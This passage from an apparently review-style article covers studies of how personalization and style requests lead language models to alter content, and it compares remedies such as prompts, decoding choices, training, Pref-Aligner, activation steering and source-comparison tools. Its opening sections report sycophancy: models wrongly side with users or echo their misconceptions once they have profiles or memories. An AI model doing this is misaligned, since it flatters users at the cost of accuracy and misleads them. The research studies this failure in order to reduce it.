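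The two studies' different results on Reddit posts are harder to explain. Both used posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and selected cases in which the community had blamed the poster. Kelley and Riedl found no consistent effect on how much blame the models assigned. Wang and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly sided with the poster 67.5% of the time without a profile, and considerably more often with one. Kelley and Riedl had first rewritten the posts in neutral language, which removed much of the poster's own case and may have left the models with less to agree with. The profiles also differed, because Wang and colleagues included the user's emotional state in theirs.

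Memories can affect factual answers too if they contain the user's mistake. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), users expressed a misconception in earlier conversations. Models with a memory system then gave more sycophantic answers to scientific and moral questions than models that received the whole chat history. Much of the increase came from extracting memories from the chat. This may be because the extracted memory keeps the user's belief but loses the discussion around it.

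This fits an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, which *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarizes. Models often agreed with a user more when they had more context about that user, but mirroring the user's viewpoint depended on being able to infer it.

A model may infer a preferred tone from these profiles, though none of them was a simple request about style. Kelley and Riedl had GPT-4o mini rate how much each fictional user would want validation instead of directness. In the debates, users with higher ratings were more likely to get an open, hedged reply, although they had never asked for one.

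## What reduces the changes in content?

Users and developers can try to protect a text's content before the model writes, while it writes or afterwards. These methods are hard to compare because researchers tested some on texts with a source and others only on questions with a known answer.

| When it acts | Remedy | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Before writing | Instructions to preserve meaning and certainty | Faithfulness, but only for certainty |
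| Before writing | A different way of picking each word | Faithfulness, but only for certainty |
| In training | Rewarding headlines that agree with the article | Faithfulness |
| Between two steps | Answering first and applying the preference later | Factual accuracy |
| Inside the model | Removing the influence of the user's history | Factual accuracy |
| After writing | Editing by the user | Style |
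| After writing | Warnings about added information | Factual accuracy |
| After writing | Helping the user compare the output with the source | Whether users notice unfaithful translations |

Only the tests of instructions and word choice included a request for a style, and that was the style of a newspaper.

### Instructions to preserve certainty

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Belem and colleagues asked models to paraphrase scientific findings or rewrite them as news, and added three instructions one after another: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate (invent material), and preserve the degree of certainty. The table shows the average share of rewrites with altered certainty.

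| | Original prompt | With all three instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| News style | 64.3% | 41.9% |
| Added change | 13.7 points | 1.8 points |

The instructions removed nearly all the change that the news style had added, but most of the change found in plain paraphrase remained. With them, a styled rewrite may therefore be about as faithful as a plain one, although about four in ten rewrites of either kind would still alter the source's certainty. These figures are averages over five models, so the style could add more change for some of them.

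Only the instruction about certainty made the errors less one-sided. The share of paraphrases that sounded more certain than the source fell from 26.7% to 24.6% with the first two instructions and to 19.4% with the third. With the third, increases and decreases in certainty were about equally common. Belem and colleagues conclude that such prompts rebalance the errors instead of preventing them.

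Some of the remaining 40% may be false alarms. In a preliminary test, an earlier version of the LLM judge compared 100 pairs of sentences that were meant to express the same certainty and reported a difference in 13 of them. People also found such pairs hard to judge.

Most models altered the certainty of radiology sentences less often when simplifying them for patients than when paraphrasing them. This may also be due to the wording of the prompts rather than the simpler style, because only the simplification prompt included instructions to preserve all clinical information and add no findings. To isolate the effect of a style, an evaluator should put the same instructions about content in both prompts.

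Other prompts have worked less well, including the requests for minimal edits in Abdulhai and colleagues' essay study. In a study of factual accuracy, Okite and colleagues tried to keep user preferences from making correct answers wrong. They asked models to reason step by step, showed them three good answers, or had them criticize and revise their own answers. None of these methods was clearly better across models than a simple prompt.

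### Always picking the most probable word

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one, a process called decoding. In their main tests, Belem and colleagues had the models draw at random from the most probable tokens. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, might seem safer, and earlier studies had found that less randomness reduced other kinds of distortion.

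But greedy decoding made the models alter certainty more often, by 9% to 20% depending on the model. Most of the additional changes made the text sound more certain.

A possible reason is that greedy decoding always picks the most probable next word, so even a slight preference for one wording decides every rewrite. Suppose a model gives "reduces" a probability of 60% and "may reduce" 40%. Random sampling would keep the hedge in about 40% of rewrites, while greedy decoding would always drop it. This explanation is untested.

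### Training on accurate and inaccurate headlines

Developers can also train a model to stay close to its source. Yang, Lian and Ao (2025) did this for personalized headlines in *Fact-Preserved Personalized News Headline Generation*. A system that adapts headlines to each reader's interests can give those interests too much weight. One article reported that the golfer Justin Rose had matched a record set by Tiger Woods. For a reader who had clicked on stories about Woods, an earlier system wrote a headline about Woods's first-round score and didn't mention Rose.

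In the last stage of training, Yang and colleagues used accurate headlines *y*⁺ and versions with planted errors *y*⁻. The model learns to minimize

*L* = −log *P*(*y*⁺) − log(1 − *P*(*y*⁻)),

averaged over the examples, which makes accurate headlines more probable and faulty ones less so. They then measured agreement with the article using FactCC, a model trained to detect contradictions between a text and its source.

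| System | Agreement with the article | Similarity to headlines the reader had clicked |
|---|---|---|
| BART, with no personalization | 86.7 | 2.7 |
| Yang and colleagues' system | 89.3 | 2.9 |
| Four earlier personalized systems | 50.2–52.7 | 3.3–3.9 |

The new system was slightly more faithful than BART, the language model it was built on, but hardly more personalized. The table therefore doesn't show that a strongly personalized headline can be just as faithful. Personalization also doesn't explain all the errors of the earlier systems, because older headline generators without personalization scored only 53 to 65.

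The same training could be applied to style. The accurate example might be a short, confident version of the medical note that keeps "may" ("The drug may reduce relapses in adults under 60; two trials disagreed"), and the faulty example might replace "may reduce" with "cuts". Yang and colleagues adapted headlines to the topics people read about, so their results can't show how well this would work for style.

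### Answering first and applying the preference later

A model that has to answer a question and satisfy a preference at the same time may let the preference interfere with its reasoning. To prevent this, Okite and colleagues split the work between two agents, which are two copies of the same model with different prompts. They call the method Pref-Aligner:

1. The generator sees only the question and answers it.
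2. The aligner sees the question, the answer and the user's preference. It adjusts the answer without answering the question again, or returns it unchanged if the preference is irrelevant.

For instance, if the user likes straightforward explanations, the aligner can cut a long solution down to its result.

The table shows how often each model failed on questions it had answered correctly without a preference. A failure means the model now gave a wrong answer, ignored the preference, or both.

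| Model | Preference in the prompt | Pref-Aligner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.0% | 6.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 26.1% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.9% | 18.1% |

The failure rates fell by 29% on average, although Okite and colleagues report an average gain of 25% in some places and 20% in another.

For Llama 3 70B, wrong answers fell from 5.6% to 1.1%, a much larger improvement than the drop in the total from 9.0% to 6.5%. The rest of the total consists of correct answers that ignored the preference, and their share rose from 3.4% (9.0 − 5.6) to 5.4% (6.5 − 1.1). The method thus made the answers more accurate but slightly less personalized.

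The remaining 1.1% probably comes from the aligner. The models used greedy decoding, so the generator should give nearly the same answer as it did without a preference.

The aligner's task was easy in these tests because the questions were multiple-choice and it only had to preserve which option the answer supported. In a translation or summary, it would have to preserve every claim. Even when the steps are separate, the aligner can still turn a faithful draft of the medical note into "The drug cuts relapses". Separating the steps also adds a second rewrite, and repeated paraphrasing made radiology sentences sound more and more certain. At a minimum, the aligner should see the source as well as the draft. When Tan and colleagues had DeepSeek polish its own translations, the translations lost much more accuracy without the source than with it.

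Writing a plain draft first and then personalizing its style lets an evaluator or the user compare the two versions and check which claims changed.

### Removing the user's history from the activations

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, intervene inside the model. They study models that receive a user's past conversations or a profile based on them, so "personalization" here means user history and not style. They define a personalization-induced hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answers correctly without the history. If *x* is the question, *u* the history and *y*\* the correct answer, a hallucination occurs when

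arg max *p*(*y* | *x*) = *y*\* and arg max *p*(*y* | *x*, *u*) ≠ *y*\*,

where arg max picks the most probable answer. This is the same kind of failure as the breakage that Okite and colleagues measured.

Sun and colleagues argue that the history moves the model's activations partly along the directions that represent facts. They write this shift as

*v* = *h*(*x*, *u*) − *h*(*x*),

the activations with the history minus those without it. Simply removing the shift every time would also ruin answers that need the history, such as the name of the user's dog. The method therefore has to detect when the history is harmful:

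1. Find the layer at which the history most strongly changes the probability of the correct answer.
2. At that layer, train a probe on cases in which the history spoiled a correct answer and cases in which it made one possible. For a new question, the probe estimates the risk *r*, between 0 and 1, that the history will do harm.
3. Adjust the activations according to *r*.

The three variants differ in the last step. The hard variant subtracts *v* whenever *r* reaches a threshold, which restores the activations the model would have had without the history. The soft variant adds γ(*r* − 0.5)*s*, where γ sets the strength and *s* is a steering vector that points from personal answers toward factual ones. This weakens the history's influence when *r* is above 0.5 and strengthens it when *r* is below. The mixed variant uses the soft correction below the threshold and the hard one above it.

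Sun and colleagues tested the method on PFQABench, a benchmark they built of 1,000 questions for 500 users. Half of the questions require the user's history, and the other half are factual questions whose answers should not depend on it. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, as scored by an LLM judge, for one of the four ways of supplying the history.

| Variant | Personal questions | Factual questions | Average |
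|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 47.2 | 17.2 | 32.2 |
| Hard | 37.6 | 80.8 | 59.2 |
| Soft | 48.4 | 20.8 | 34.6 |
| Mixed | 46.4 | 75.2 | 60.8 |

The mixed variant had the best average for all three models and all four ways of supplying the history. When Sun and colleagues replaced the probe with random guesses, the mixed variant's average in this test fell from 60.8 to 17.2.

The uncorrected model got only 17.2% of the factual questions right, which suggests that the benchmark concentrates on cases where the history is misleading. The gains in everyday use would probably be much smaller.

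A second experiment tested whether a personalized model teaches its users false beliefs. Two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, stood in for the users. They questioned larger models about 100 unfamiliar facts and then answered on their own. Learners with a personalized teacher were 10.5% less accurate on average, and the mixed correction recovered 7.0%. Small models may accept a teacher's answers more readily than people would, so the experiment shows that errors can be passed on, but not how often people would adopt them.

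This method would be harder to use for style. Only some of the benchmark's questions need the history, so the model can ignore it for the rest. But every sentence in a styled summary has to follow both the source and the style. Subtracting the style's entire effect whenever a claim might change would return the plain version.

The probe may be more useful than the correction. A developer could train a probe on rewrites that lost a claim and rewrites that kept every claim, then reduce the steering strength when the probe detects a risk of losing one. Tran and colleagues' search for a steering strength doesn't include this check. Using a probe requires access to the model's activations, which companies that offer models only through an online service don't usually provide.

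### Editing by the user

The user can also correct the text by hand. Baumler and colleagues studied this with texts such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. The 81 participants wrote some texts alone. For others, they listed the details they wanted to include, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it until it sounded like them.

The edited texts stayed closer to the model's style than to the participants' own, but the participants rated them just as representative of their style as the texts they wrote without assistance. Their ratings of the edited texts correlated only weakly (0.24) with the similarity measured by a model trained to recognize authors.

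The participants may have been right. The measurement may include features that people don't consider part of their style. It also compared each person's edited texts with samples from different writing tasks, and the same person's eulogy and apology may differ.

The study did not measure faithfulness, but participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the edited texts. One participant changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". Participants could recognize such mistakes because they had supplied the details themselves. The study didn't count the mistakes they missed, so the figure doesn't show how reliable this kind of editing is.

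### Checking the output against the source

A second model could compare the output with its source before the user sees it. Belem and colleagues suggest generating several rewrites and rejecting those that alter certainty, but they did not test this. With all three instructions, 41.9% of the news rewrites altered certainty. If three rewrites of the same finding failed independently, all three would fail about 7% of the time (0.419³). The real figure would be higher, because a finding that is hard to rewrite once is probably hard every time, and the checking model would also make mistakes.

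Another option is to show users each change and let them decide. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) tested an editor called InkSync, in which a model proposes edits that the user can accept or reject. If an edit contains information that was not in the document, the editor displays a warning and suggests web searches to verify it. The model, GPT-4, labeled whether each edit added new information, and its labels matched a manual check in 97.5% of 200 edits.

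In the test, 35 people adapted travel agency emails for particular customers, using a model that the researchers had set up to insert errors into about half of its suggestions. Participants kept out 43.5% of the inaccurate edits with the warnings and searches, compared with 23.4% without them. When someone also reviewed the finished email in a view that highlighted the model's contributions, the two stages together caught 73%.

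These errors were false statements about the world, such as a wrong detail about a destination, so the test measured factual accuracy. The warning compares the edit with the existing text, so it could also help protect faithfulness, but it covers only additions and would not alert a user if the edit dropped a "may" or an age limit.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested whether people can recognize an unfaithful translation into a language they don't know. They showed 73 English speakers with little Spanish 20 English texts about COVID-19 with Spanish translations, half of which were not safe to share. Participants first decided alone whether to share each translation with a neighbour, then decided again with one of four kinds of help:

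| Help | Correct decisions | Correct decisions changed to wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Errors highlighted in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| A language model's assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| The Spanish translated back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| A table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

A language model used the English source to write the questions for the table. It then answered them twice, once from the source and once from the Spanish translated back into English. For the medical note, one row might contain the question "Whom does the finding cover?", with the answers "adults under 60" from the source and "not stated" from the back-translation.

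Every kind of help except the highlights, which marked words the participants couldn't read, significantly improved participants' decisions. The assessment told them whether the translation was good, which led some to abandon a correct decision, whereas the table let them compare the content themselves. Participants rated the assessment and the table as equally helpful, so asking users which they preferred would not have identified the better one.

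Even with the table, people made the wrong decision almost one time in four, and they were better at approving good translations than at spotting bad ones. Like QuestEval, the table misses any change that its questions don't cover. Translating the text back can also introduce new errors or restore a missing hedge. Rewrites within one language avoid this problem, because the user can read both versions.

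None of these tests involved a style request, but a similar comparison could be used to write a note telling the user what changed in the restyled text. For the medical note, it might list the change from "may reduce" to the more certain "cuts", and the omission of the age limit and the two trials that disagreed. The user could then restore the age limit and keep the short sentences.

The model that wrote the text could also write such a note. The aligner in Okite and colleagues' method already returns a short explanation of how it adjusted the answer. However, a model that drops a hedge without detecting the change will not list it, so a separate comparison with the source would be more reliable.

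In keeping with Nord's duty to explain, the note should also stay with the text if the user passes it on. A patient who receives the rewritten text from a relative has not seen the original and, without the note, would have no reason to ask about an age limit.
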